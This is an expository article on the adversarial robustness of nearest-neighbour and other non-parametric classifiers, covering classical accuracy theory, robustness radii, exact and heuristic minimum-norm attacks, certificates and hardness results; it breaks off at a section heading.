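# Adversarial robustness of nearest-neighbour and other non-parametric classifiers

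## Non-parametric classifiers and how their robustness is defined

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a digit to an image of handwriting or "fraud" to a card payment. Parametric methods such as logistic regression use the training data to set a fixed number of parameters and then no longer need the data. Non-parametric methods keep the training data, or partition the space of inputs based on where the data lie, and label a new input from the examples near it. The best known is the nearest-neighbour rule, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed in 1951. In its simplest form, it gives an input the label of the closest stored example.

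An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label. Most research concerns neural networks, but nearest-neighbour rules have adversarial examples too. They are also easier to analyse, because the stored points determine the decision boundary and a large body of theory describes their accuracy. That theory covers how often a rule is right at a random input, whereas robustness concerns how far an input can move before its label changes.

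### Four kinds of non-parametric classifier

Given training points x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, each 0 or 1, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) finds the k points closest to an input x and outputs their majority label. An odd k avoids tied votes.

A histogram classifier cuts the input space into a grid and outputs the majority label among the training points in the same cell as x. The cells can be cubes of one size, as in the cubic histogram rule analysed in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi). They can also depend on the data. The version in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) starts from one big cube and keeps splitting any cube that holds more than a set number of points.

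A kernel classifier gives every training point xᵢ a vote that shrinks with its distance from the input x. The vote's size is K(d(x, xᵢ)/h), where d is the distance, K is a decreasing function such as K(u) = exp(−u²), and the bandwidth h sets how quickly votes shrink with distance.

All three have the same form. Each outputs 1 when

w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ > 1/2,

where the weights wᵢ(x) are non-negative and sum to one. (Authors differ on how to settle an exact tie.) For k-NN the weight is 1/k for each of the k nearest points and 0 for the rest. For a histogram it is 1/m for each of the m points in x's cell. For a kernel classifier it is the kernel vote divided by the total of all the votes. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri add a condition to the general definition: the weights may depend on where the training points lie, but not on their labels.

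Suppose three training points lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from x and have labels 1, 0 and 0. The 1-NN weights are (1, 0, 0), so 1-NN outputs 1. The 3-NN weights are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so 3-NN outputs 0. With the kernel exp(−u²) and h = 1, the weights are about (0.95, 0.05, 0.00) and the output is 1. With h = 3, they are about (0.47, 0.34, 0.19) and the output is 0. A large bandwidth therefore has much the same effect as a large k.

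A nearest-prototype classifier stores a smaller set of labelled points, the prototypes, and gives x the label of the closest one. Prototypes need not be training examples, and training usually uses the labels to place them, so the output is not in general a weighted vote in the sense above. Geometrically, it is still a 1-NN classifier whose stored points are the prototypes.

### Distances

Three distances recur in this literature. For a change δ to an input, the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate. They can rank the same changes differently. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. A shift of 0.1 in every pixel has ℓ∞ size 0.1, ℓ2 size 2.8 and ℓ1 size 78.4. Turning one pixel from black to white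 is a change of size 1 under all three.

The classifier uses a distance to find neighbours, and the analyst uses a distance to measure the size of an attacker's change. These distances can differ; for example, a 1-NN classifier that searches by ℓ2 may face an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget.

### What the classical theory guarantees

Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. The label can be random even for a fixed x, because the recorded features may not determine it. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, and no classifier is more accurate. It errs at x with probability m(x) = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the average of m(x) over inputs is the Bayes error, R∗.

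The founding result on 1-NN comes from Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. As the sample grows, the nearest neighbour of x moves arbitrarily close to x, so its label behaves like an independent draw that equals 1 with probability η(x). The label of x is another such draw. The two disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), and the error of 1-NN therefore tends to the average of that quantity:

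E[2η(1 − η)] ≤ 2R∗(1 − R∗) ≤ 2R∗.

With unlimited data, 1-NN errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule. Cover and Hart describe this result in their abstract by saying that half the classification information in an infinite sample lies in the nearest neighbour (reprinted in Cover, 1982, *This Week's Citation Classic*).

The value 2R∗(1 − R∗) is an upper bound on the limit of the 1-NN error, though it is often quoted as the limit itself, for example in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018). The exact limit is 2R∗(1 − R∗) minus twice the variance of m(x), so the two are equal only when m(x) is constant. If m(x) = 0.1 everywhere, R∗ is 0.1 and the 1-NN error tends to 0.18. If instead m(x) is 0 on 80% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 20%, R∗ is still 0.1 but the 1-NN error tends to 0.1.

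According to *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981), Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a density and that both the density and η are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye gave two proofs without those assumptions, one of them due to Charles Stone, so the limit holds for every distribution.

Larger values of k give a lower limiting error. In the example with m(x) = 0.1 everywhere, it is 0.18 for k = 1, about 0.122 for k = 3 and about 0.107 for k = 5. Devroye and colleagues prove in their textbook that for a fixed odd k it never exceeds R∗(1 + √(2/k)). For the limiting error to equal R∗, k has to grow with the sample size n, but more slowly than n (k → ∞ and k/n → 0). Increasing k averages out the randomness in the labels, and the condition on k/n keeps all k neighbours close to x. Stone proved in 1977 that under these two conditions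 the error of k-NN tends to R∗ whatever the distribution. This was the first result of that kind for any rule. Cubic histograms have the same property if the cells shrink slowly enough that the number of points in a typical cell grows without limit.

A classifier can have these strong guarantees and still be extremely fragile. Devroye and colleagues describe a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 in which half the probability is spread uniformly over the interval and half is on the rational numbers. The label is 1 for rational inputs and 0 for irrational ones. The Bayes error is zero, and the error of 1-NN tends to zero. Yet every interval, however short, contains both rational and irrational numbers, so an arbitrarily small change to any input can flip the answer of the perfectly accurate rule.

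### The attacker, the robustness radius and astuteness

Wang and colleagues set out the threat model that most later work on nearest neighbours adopts. The attacker acts at test time and can alter the classifier's inputs, but not its training data or procedure. The attacker is also "white-box", so they know everything about the classifier, which for k-NN means k, the distance and the full training set. They aim to move an input x by at most r so that the classifier's label for it changes.

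The robustness radius ρ(f, x) of a classifier f at x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label:

ρ(f, x) = inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

The input x′ that attains this distance is the minimum-norm adversarial example. The infimum allows for the case where x′ lies exactly on a boundary and an attacker has to move slightly past it. No attack can succeed at x with a change smaller than ρ(f, x).

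Wang and colleagues point out that only a constant classifier has a robustness radius of at least r at every possible input, since any other classifier has a decision boundary with inputs right beside it. Astuteness at radius r instead measures how often a classifier f is both correct and robust on inputs that actually arise. It is the probability that a random example (x, y) has f(x) = y and that f keeps that label under every change to x of size up to r. At r = 0 astuteness is ordinary accuracy, and it never increases as r grows.

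On a finite test set, the corresponding measure is robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly both before and under attack. A successful attack proves that ρ(f, x) is no larger than the change it used, but a failed attack does not prove a lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured against a particular attack can therefore overstate the true robust accuracy. An estimate guaranteed not to overstate it requires a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on ρ(f, x).

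A small example shows how much accuracy and astuteness can differ. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. The training set has 100 points, at 0.005, 0.015, ..., 0.995. The ten points at 0.045, 0.145, ..., 0.945 have the wrong label.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Astuteness at r = 0.02 | Astuteness at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0 |
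| 3-NN | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Always output 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 1-NN classifier is wrong only on the ten short intervals around the mislabelled points, which cover a tenth of the inputs. But every input except the endpoint at 1 is less than 0.05 from a change of label, so an attacker with that budget can change the prediction on all of them. The constant classifier resists every attack but is useless because it ignores its input. Even so, it has higher astuteness than 1-NN at both radii. The 3-NN classifier outvotes each mislabelled point and recovers the true boundary at 0.5. This result depends a good deal on how the example spaces out its errors, since random noise in a large sample will eventually put two wrong labels side by side.

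Poor robustness can come from the Bayes classifier itself as well as from noisy training data. In an example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, inputs are again uniform between 0 and 1, and η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r). (The paper omits the factor of 1/2 in front of the sine, without which η would leave the range of a probability.) For r = 0.1, the Bayes classifier switches label every 0.025. It is right about 82% of the time, the best any rule can do, but its astuteness at radius 0.1 is zero. A constant rule is right half the time and has astuteness 1/2. The most accurate classifier can therefore differ from the most astute one, which the literature calls r-optimal.

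### Why gradient attacks miss, and the 2016 transfer experiments

The standard attacks on neural networks use gradients. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, computes how the network's training loss changes with each input coordinate and moves every coordinate by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. A k-NN classifier has no usable gradient because its vote is constant on regions of the input space (for k = 1, on the Voronoi cells, each of which holds the inputs closer to one training point than to any other). The gradient is zero inside a region and undefined on its border. The same is true of histogram classifiers. A kernel classifier with a smooth kernel does have a usable gradient, since its vote total varies smoothly with x.

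None of this increases the distance to the nearest differently labelled input. In the example above, the 1-NN vote has zero gradient almost everywhere, but its astuteness at radius 0.05 is zero.

This difficulty arose in the early experiments on nearest neighbours. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) studied transferability, meaning how often adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. They trained a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a 1-NN classifier on MNIST, crafted adversarial examples against each, and tested them on the others. To attack 1-NN, they replaced the single nearest point with a smooth average over all training points, weighted by exp(−distance²). This average is the kernel classifier defined earlier, with bandwidth 1, so the gradients came from an approximation of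 1-NN rather than 1-NN itself.

Adversarial examples generally transferred well between types of model. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network and 1-NN were the exceptions, and Papernot and colleagues described both as resilient to examples made for other types of model. Wang and colleagues later also found in their own experiments that attacks built on other kinds of classifier did poorly against nearest neighbours.

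This is weak evidence that nearest neighbours are robust, largely for reasons found in the 2016 paper itself. In a companion experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images and measured how often adversarial images made for one model fooled others of the same type. They report tuning the attacks until the model under direct attack misclassified nearly all of its 10,000 adversarial images, with ε = 0.3 for the gradient method. That is nearly a third of each pixel's range, so the result is little guide to the typical robustness radius. It does show that a model can fail under direct attack even when adversarial images transfer poorly. 1-NN models showed less transfer than neural networks, which Papernot and colleagues suggested "could simply stem from their non-differentiability".

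Results for neural networks also suggest that a model can resist transferred adversarial examples without being robust to direct attacks. The neural network was the hardest model to fool in the comparison across types, with misclassification rates between 0.82% and 38.27%, yet the field began with direct attacks on undefended neural networks. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) likewise reports experiments suggesting that a non-robust model need not be susceptible to transferred examples, and adds that the reasons for transfer are poorly understood.

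Papernot and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate each classifier, starting from 100 images and querying the classifier for labels. The best imitation of 1-NN agreed with it on 85.67% of the MNIST test set. Agreement on ordinary images does not determine where the decision boundary lies between them, and an attack has to cross that boundary. A transferred example tests 1-NN only in a direction that fooled a different model, whereas the robustness radius is the smallest distance to the boundary over all directions. For a nearest-neighbour rule, the stored points determine this radius exactly.

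## The smallest adversarial change for a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier

A 1-NN classifier's output is constant on each Voronoi cell, so to change the output at an input z, an attacker must move z into the cell of a training point with a different label. The minimum-norm adversarial example is the point closest to z in any of these cells.

Under the ℓ2 distance, the inputs equally far from two training points form a flat surface, the bisector, which passes through the points' midpoint at right angles to the line joining them. The cell of a training point x_j is the region on x_j's side of its bisector with every other training point. The cell is therefore convex and has at most n − 1 flat faces, where n is the number of training points.

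Computing all the cells explicitly works only in low dimensions. The time grows like n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉ for inputs with d coordinates, and for the 784 pixels of MNIST the exponent is 392. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) avoided this by describing each cell with inequalities and searching it directly, without listing its faces and corners.

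### One convex program per opposing point

Call a training point "own-label" if it has the label that the classifier gives z, and "opposing" otherwise. The index i runs over own-label points and j over opposing ones. A change δ carries z into the territory of an opposing point x_j if z + δ is at least as close to x_j as to every own-label point:

‖z + δ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − x_i‖² for every i.

Expanding both sides and cancelling the common term ‖z + δ‖² leaves

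δ · (x_j − x_i) ≥ (‖z − x_j‖² − ‖z − x_i‖²)/2 for every i.

The left-hand side is linear in δ and the right-hand side is constant, so each own-label point contributes one linear constraint. For each opposing point x_j, the attacker minimises ½‖δ‖² subject to these constraints. This is a convex quadratic program, so any local minimum is also global. Solving it for every x_j and taking the shortest δ gives the exact robustness radius.

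The constraints do not compare x_j with other opposing points, because the label still changes if z + δ is closer to one of those than to x_j. Adding these comparisons would enlarge each program without altering the smallest perturbation found across all the programs.

If the attacker's budget is measured in ℓ∞, only the objective changes. The problem becomes a linear program that minimises one extra variable t, subject to the constraints above and to −t ≤ δ_m ≤ t for every coordinate m. For an ℓ1 budget, the linear program has a separate bound on each |δ_m| and minimises the sum of the bounds. In all three cases the classifier still finds neighbours by ℓ2 distance.

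Both types of program can be solved in polynomial time, and there is at most one program per training point, so the whole computation takes polynomial time. Wang, Liu and colleagues contrast this with neural networks built from rectified linear units and with ensembles of decision trees, for which the same problem is NP-hard (every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case). In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) derived the same attack as a case of a general attack on any classifier whose output is constant on convex polyhedra. They credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) with introducing the 1-NN version concurrently in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, a paper mainly about using Voronoi cells to train neural networks.

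### A worked example

Let the test point be z = (0, 0), with one negative training point a = (−1, 0) and one positive training point p = (0, 4). The classifier outputs "negative", since a is at distance 1 and p at distance 4. There is one opposing point and one constraint. With p − a = (1, 4) and (16 − 1)/2 = 7.5, it reads

δ₁ + 4δ₂ ≥ 7.5.

The shortest δ that satisfies it points along (1, 4) and has length 15/(2√17) ≈ 1.819. It moves z to about (0.44, 1.76), which is 2.28 from both a and p. Moving straight towards p (δ₁ = 0) requires a longer change, with δ₂ = 1.875. The best direction leans away from a because increasing the distance to a helps the attacker, as does reducing the distance to p.

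Adding a second negative point b = (1, 0) introduces a second constraint, −δ₁ + 4δ₂ ≥ 7.5. The previous solution fails because (0.44, 1.76) is 1.85 from b, and the classifier still outputs "negative" there. The nearest point of p's cell is now (0, 1.875), the corner where the two bisectors meet. The robustness radius therefore rises to 1.875, and moving straight towards p becomes optimal.

For an ℓ∞ attacker, the radius with a alone is 1.5, attained by the change (1.5, 1.5). Adding b raises the radius to 1.875, because shifting to either side now loses more than it gains.

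### The distance to a bisector and a lower bound

The calculation with a and p works for any pair. The shortest δ that satisfies a single constraint δ · v ≥ c, with c positive, has length c/‖v‖. Substituting v = x_j − x_i and the right-hand side from above gives the distance from z to the bisector of x_i and x_j:

(‖z − x_j‖² − ‖z − x_i‖²) / (2‖x_i − x_j‖).

If z is already on x_j's side, this expression is negative and z satisfies that constraint without moving, so the distance counts as 0.

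To reach the territory of x_j, the attacker has to get past the bisector of x_j with every own-label point, including the farthest one. The cost of reaching x_j is therefore at least the largest of these distances over i. The attacker is free to choose the target, so the smallest such value over j is a lower bound on the robustness radius:

ρ ≥ min over j of max over i of (‖z − x_j‖² − ‖z − x_i‖²) / (2‖x_i − x_j‖).

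This bound is a certificate that can be computed without optimisation, and a version exists for larger k. With a and p it gives 1.819, the exact radius. With b added it still gives 1.819, because each bisector separately is that far from z. The true radius is then 1.875, because the change must cross both bisectors at once.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a test for when the bound is exact. The test uses the pair (i, j) that produces the bound and the point where the shortest path from z meets that pair's bisector. If that point is at least as close to x_j as to every own-label point, it is a minimum-norm adversarial example and no further computation is needed. The point (0.44, 1.76) passes this test before b is added and fails it afterwards.

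A simpler certificate uses only the triangle inequality. Let d be the distance from z to the nearest point with its own label, and D the distance to the nearest opposing point. A move of size r brings z closer to any opposing point by at most r and takes it farther from the nearest own-label point by at most r, so the label cannot change until 2r reaches D − d. The certified radius is therefore (D − d)/2, which is 1.5 in the example, with or without b.

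Voráček and Hein prove that the bisector bound is never worse than the triangle-inequality bound. For ℓ2, let D now be the distance from z to any opposing point x_j, and let x_i be the nearest own-label point, at distance d from z. The bisector distance is (D − d)/2 multiplied by (D + d)/‖x_i − x_j‖. The second factor is at least 1 because the direct path from x_i to x_j is no longer than the path through z. The two certificates agree only if z lies on the segment between the two points. In the example the factor is 5/√17 ≈ 1.21. Because the proof uses only the nearest own-label point, a simpler bisector bound that ignores all other own-label points is still at least as good as the triangle-inequality bound, and it takes the same order of computation.

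For attackers whose budget is measured in another norm, Voráček and Hein replace ‖x_i − x_j‖ in the denominator with the dual norm of x_i − x_j, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker and the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 attacker. The ℓ1 norm of p − a is 5, so for an ℓ∞ attacker the formula gives 15/10 = 1.5, the same value as the linear program.

### The dual problem, and how screening cuts the cost

The bisector bound is also the simplest case of a more general device. Every quadratic program has a dual, a second optimisation problem whose values are lower bounds on the answer to the first. To form it here, give each own-label point a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, and write v_i = x_j − x_i and c_i for the right-hand side of its constraint. The dual problem is to maximise

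D(λ) = Σ λ_i c_i − ½‖Σ λ_i v_i‖².

For any non-negative multipliers, D(λ) is at most the minimum of ½‖δ‖², so √(2D(λ)) is a lower bound on the distance to x_j's territory whenever D(λ) is positive. The bound is exact at the best multipliers, provided that x_j does not coincide with an own-label point, and the optimal change is then δ = Σ λ_i v_i. Attackers and defenders can therefore both stop before reaching the optimum. Any feasible δ gives a valid adversarial example, and any choice of a set of non-negative multipliers for each opposing point gives a valid certificate.

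Setting all multipliers but one to zero gives exactly the distance to a single bisector. In the example with both a and b, the best single multiplier is 7.5/17 ≈ 0.44, which gives a distance of 1.819. Using two multipliers, both equal to 15/64 ≈ 0.23, gives the true radius of 1.875.

The dual is also easier to solve. A multiplier can be positive only if the solution lies on that point's bisector, and few bisectors meet at any one solution. In 100 MNIST subproblems, Wang, Liu and colleagues found about 50 positive multipliers on average out of some 7,600. Their solver therefore starts with every multiplier at zero and adjusts one at a time, choosing the one with the largest projected gradient. Initially, this is the multiplier for the constraint that the current δ violates most. On a tenth of the MNIST training set, the solver ran more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers.

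Two screening rules reduce the work further, and both rely on bisector distances.

The first removes constraints within a program. If z is already on x_j's side of a bisector, and farther from the bisector than the length of the optimal δ, then δ cannot move z across it and the constraint is irrelevant. The length of the optimal δ is unknown in advance, but it is at most the distance from z to x_j, since the attacker could move z to x_j itself.

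The second rule discards whole programs. Suppose the search has already found an adversarial example at distance 1.5. If the bisector between an opposing point and some own-label point is more than 1.5 from z, that opposing point cannot give a closer example, so its program can be skipped. The algorithm visits opposing points in order of distance from z, because near ones tend to give small changes, which let the rule discard more of the remaining programs. For each opposing point it checks only eight own-label points.

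An MNIST test image has about 54,000 training points from other classes, and each gives one quadratic program. Sorting and screening left an average of 2.53 programs to solve. Without sorting, the average was 25.49 and the computation took more than four times as long. Before these improvements, a commercial solver needed 20 seconds for a single program with 6,000 training points. The full method computed exact radii for 100 test images in about three minutes.

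The "exact" radius assumes that the attacker may move z anywhere. But pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so some of the nearest points in opposing cells are not valid images. Voráček and Hein add this restriction to the programs, which can increase the radius but never reduce it. The unrestricted radius is therefore a lower bound for an attacker limited to valid images.

### When the classifier searches by another distance

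Polynomial time depends on flat bisectors, and only ℓ2 guarantees those. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that Voronoi cells need not be convex under other ℓp distances. Voráček and Hein worked out the consequences for nearest-prototype classifiers, which include 1-NN, on inputs confined to the range 0 to 1:

| Distance used by the classifier | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
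| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) reaches matching results by studying counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change about an input for the classifier to decide otherwise. The closest counterfactual is the same as the minimum-norm adversarial example. Deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance takes polynomial time for ℓ2 but is NP-complete for ℓ1, and also for binary inputs when the distance is the number of flipped entries.

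These are worst-case results, and practical instances can be much easier. Barceló and colleagues used integer programming and satisfiability solvers to compute explanations for 1-NN in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points. In one example with black-and-white MNIST digits, changing 13 of the 784 pixels changes the classification from 4 to 9.

### How far weaker attacks overshoot

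Before the exact method existed, researchers tested nearest neighbours with heuristics such as the direct attack, which moves z in a straight line towards the nearest opposing training point. Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner suggested in 2019 that the smallest change always lies on such a line. The example with a and p is a counterexample, though the straight move there is only about 3% longer than the optimal one. In general, the straight move is 1/cos θ times the distance to the bisector, where θ is the angle at x_j between the directions to z and to x_i, and this ratio has no upper limit. With z = (0, 0), an own-label point at (1, 9.9) and an opposing point at (0, 10), the straight move has length 4.95 and the optimal one only 0.49.

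Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri used the direct attack in their 2018 experiments, but their printed formula for it, x + r(x − x′)/‖x − x′‖, has the wrong sign and moves x directly away from the opposing point x′. The correct formula is x + r(x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖. The error is probably only in the text, since the direct attack was more effective in their experiments than the alternative they tried.

The kernel-substitute attack is the smoothed attack of the 2016 transfer experiments with an adjustable bandwidth c. Each point's vote is exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/c). When c is very small, only the nearest own-label point x_i and the nearest opposing point x_j matter, and the gradient of the logarithm of their vote ratio points along x_j − x_i. This is the shortest route to their bisector, so a well-tuned kernel attack can beat the straight-line attack. When c is large, the gradient averages over many points that don't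 affect the 1-NN output. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tuned c to 0.1 for MNIST.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the exact radius with approximations on 100 correctly classified MNIST test images. The mean exact ℓ2 radius was 1.491, and the bisector bound certified a mean radius of 1.370. The mean perturbation was 1.616 for the kernel substitute, 1.851 for moving straight towards a nearby opposing point, and 4.561 for moving towards the mean image of another class. Solving the program for only the nearest opposing point gave 1.530, and solving it for the ten nearest gave 1.491, which matches the exact mean to three decimals.

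Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on nine two-class datasets, using ℓ2 distance to find neighbours and ℓ∞ distance to measure changes. Their black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs, querying it repeatedly to search for the boundary. Their approximate attack solves the programs only for nearby cells. Each entry is the mean distance from 100 correctly classified test inputs to the adversarial examples found for them.

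| Dataset | Features | Direct | Black-box | Kernel substitute | Approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 14 | 0.442 | 0.336 | 0.379 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.223 | 0.364 | 0.358 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.130 | 0.199 | 0.246 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.165 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 against 6 | 25 | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.187 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
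| Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 5 | 25 | 0.187 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| Fourclass | 2 | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Halfmoon | 2 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 25 | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.262 | 0.073 | 0.070 |

On MNIST, the direct attack makes the classifier look 2.3 times as robust as it is, and the black-box attack 3.6 times. Across the nine datasets, the best of the three heuristics overstates the mean radius by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. The errors are smallest on the two datasets with only two features, where there are few directions for a heuristic to miss. The kernel substitute does worst on most datasets, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues set c to 1.

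Yang and colleagues measured the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST distances on 25 features per image, not on pixels. They computed these features by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of pixels that vary most across the data, and then scaled each one to the range 0 to 1. A radius of 0.070 means the attacker can move each feature by up to 7% of its range.

Gradient attacks also overstate the smallest adversarial change on full-size images. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) compared attacks on a 1-NN classifier for the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each and all 784 pixels. The exact attack found a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.475. Their earlier gradient attack needed 3.434 (39% more), and their improved one needed 2.748 (11% more). Yang and colleagues' implementation of the exact attack, which uses a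 general-purpose solver, took about 30 hours, while the gradient attacks took between one and five minutes.

Exact radii give the exact robust error of 1-NN, which no better attack can raise. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST raise the error of 1-NN from 3.41% to 27.06%. The error of a small convolutional neural network rose from 1.07% to at least 81.68% under attack, and their verification method could not certify any image. They do not report training the network for robustness, so the comparison is with an ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, 1-NN's advantage nearly disappears, with 78.25% error against at least 81.85% for the network. They add that on harder image collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet, 1-NN makes too many errors on unaltered images to be comparable.

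## Attacks on k-nearest-neighbour classifiers when k is larger than one

An attacker fools 1-NN by moving the input closer to one opposing training point than to every training point with the input's own label. To fool 3-NN, the attacker needs two opposing points among the three nearest, and the third can still have the input's own label.

The earlier example shows the effect. The test point is z = (0, 0), the negative points are a = (−1, 0) and b = (1, 0), and the positive point is p = (0, 4). Now add a second positive point q = (0, 5) and set k = 3. The three points nearest to z are a, b and p, so the classifier outputs "negative". To change this, the attacker must bring q into the three nearest, which means pushing out either a or b. Pushing out b requires z + δ to be at least as close to q as to b:

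−δ₁ + 5δ₂ ≥ 12.

The shortest δ that satisfies this has length 12/√26 ≈ 2.353. It moves z to about (−0.46, 2.31), where p is at distance 1.75, a at 2.37, and q and b both at 2.73. Moving straight up requires a length of 2.4. For 1-NN on the same four points, the radius is 1.875 and moving straight up is optimal. Against 3-NN, a can remain among the three nearest neighbours, so the attacker can use a shorter perturbation by also moving towards a and away from b. Moving towards b instead works equally well.

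### Order-k Voronoi cells

The order-k Voronoi cell of a set U of k training points contains the inputs whose k nearest training points are U, meaning that every point in U is at least as close to the input as every point outside U. Under ℓ2 these k(n − k) comparisons are linear in the input, as they are for k = 1, so each cell is a convex polyhedron and one quadratic program gives its distance from z. The vote is constant within a cell, so the exact radius is the smallest such distance over all cells whose vote differs from the vote at z.

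The difficulty is that there can be as many as C(n, k) cells, one for each choice of k points from n. The example has four possible cells with three constraints each. Two of them, {a, p, q} and {b, p, q}, have a positive majority. The cell {a, b, p} contains z. The cell {a, b, q} is empty because p lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points and so is never the farthest of the four.

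A training set of 2,000 points contains about 1.3 billion sets of three points and 2.7 × 10¹⁴ sets of five. If the points are split evenly between two labels, about 666 million of the sets of three have a majority label that differs from a given test point's, and the exact attack on 3-NN solves a program with 5,991 constraints for each of them. Yang and colleagues' exact attack on 1-NN took 30 hours on a training set of this size, with about 1,000 programs per test image. At the same speed per program, the exact attack on 3-NN would take more than 2,000 years.

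Barceló and colleagues avoid specifying all k neighbours. Their attacker picks (k + 1)/2 opposing points to form the majority and up to (k − 1)/2 own-label points to ignore. Each chosen opposing point must be at least as close to the perturbed input as every remaining own-label point. Each choice gives one program. For k = 1 there are no points to ignore, so the programs are exactly those of the 1-NN attack. For k = 3 and the same 2,000 points, there are still about 500 million programs.

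### How hard exact search is

For any fixed odd k, the number of programs is polynomial in n, so an exact attack on a classifier that uses ℓ2 distance takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with k. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when k is part of the input and W[1]-hard when k is the parameter. W[1]-hardness means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm's running time is bounded by a fixed power of n times a factor that depends only on k.

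Their proof turns the search for a clique, a set of t vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other, into an attack on a (2t − 1)-NN classifier. Each vertex becomes a positive training point at distance α from the origin. Points for joined vertices are also at distance α from each other, and points for unjoined vertices are farther apart. The test point is at the origin, together with t negative points (the proof later spreads these out slightly). To win the vote, the attacker must move the test point at least as close to t positive points as it is to the origin. The shortest such move has length α√(t/(2(t + 1))) if the t points form a clique, and is longer if any two are unjoined, because the points then lie in more widely spread directions. The length of the smallest adversarial change therefore shows whether the graph has a clique of size t. The construction uses more than n² features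 for a graph with n vertices, so it does not show that the problem is hard for data with few features.

If the classifier finds neighbours by ℓ1 distance, the problem stays NP-complete for every odd k, even with only (k + 1)/2 training points of each label. For 3-NN that is four points in total, so the difficulty comes from the number of features. The proof encodes a knapsack problem in which each feature is an item. The attacker either moves a feature past both training points, which uses the item's full weight of the perturbation budget, or leaves it alone.

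Suppose an attacker can change certain features by any amount but cannot change the others. Under ℓ1 distance or on binary inputs, deciding whether this attacker can flip the label takes polynomial time for 1-NN, but Barceló and colleagues show that it is NP-hard for any fixed odd k of 3 or more. Under ℓ2 distance, it takes polynomial time for every fixed k.

Even approximate answers may be hard to compute, at least for binary inputs. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, study an objective that adds the squared error between the model's output and a target to a weighted cost of the change. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for k-NN models can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, for any polynomial p.

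This result cannot hold for the plain distance problem with 1-NN, because the nearest opposing training point is always an adversarial example and, with d binary features, is at most d times as far away as the closest adversarial example. The hardness must therefore come from larger k or from the combined objective. Artelt and colleagues leave approximation with continuous features as an open problem. Practical attacks on k-NN are heuristics without a guaranteed approximation factor, so their performance has to be measured experimentally.

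### Searching the cells of nearby opposing points

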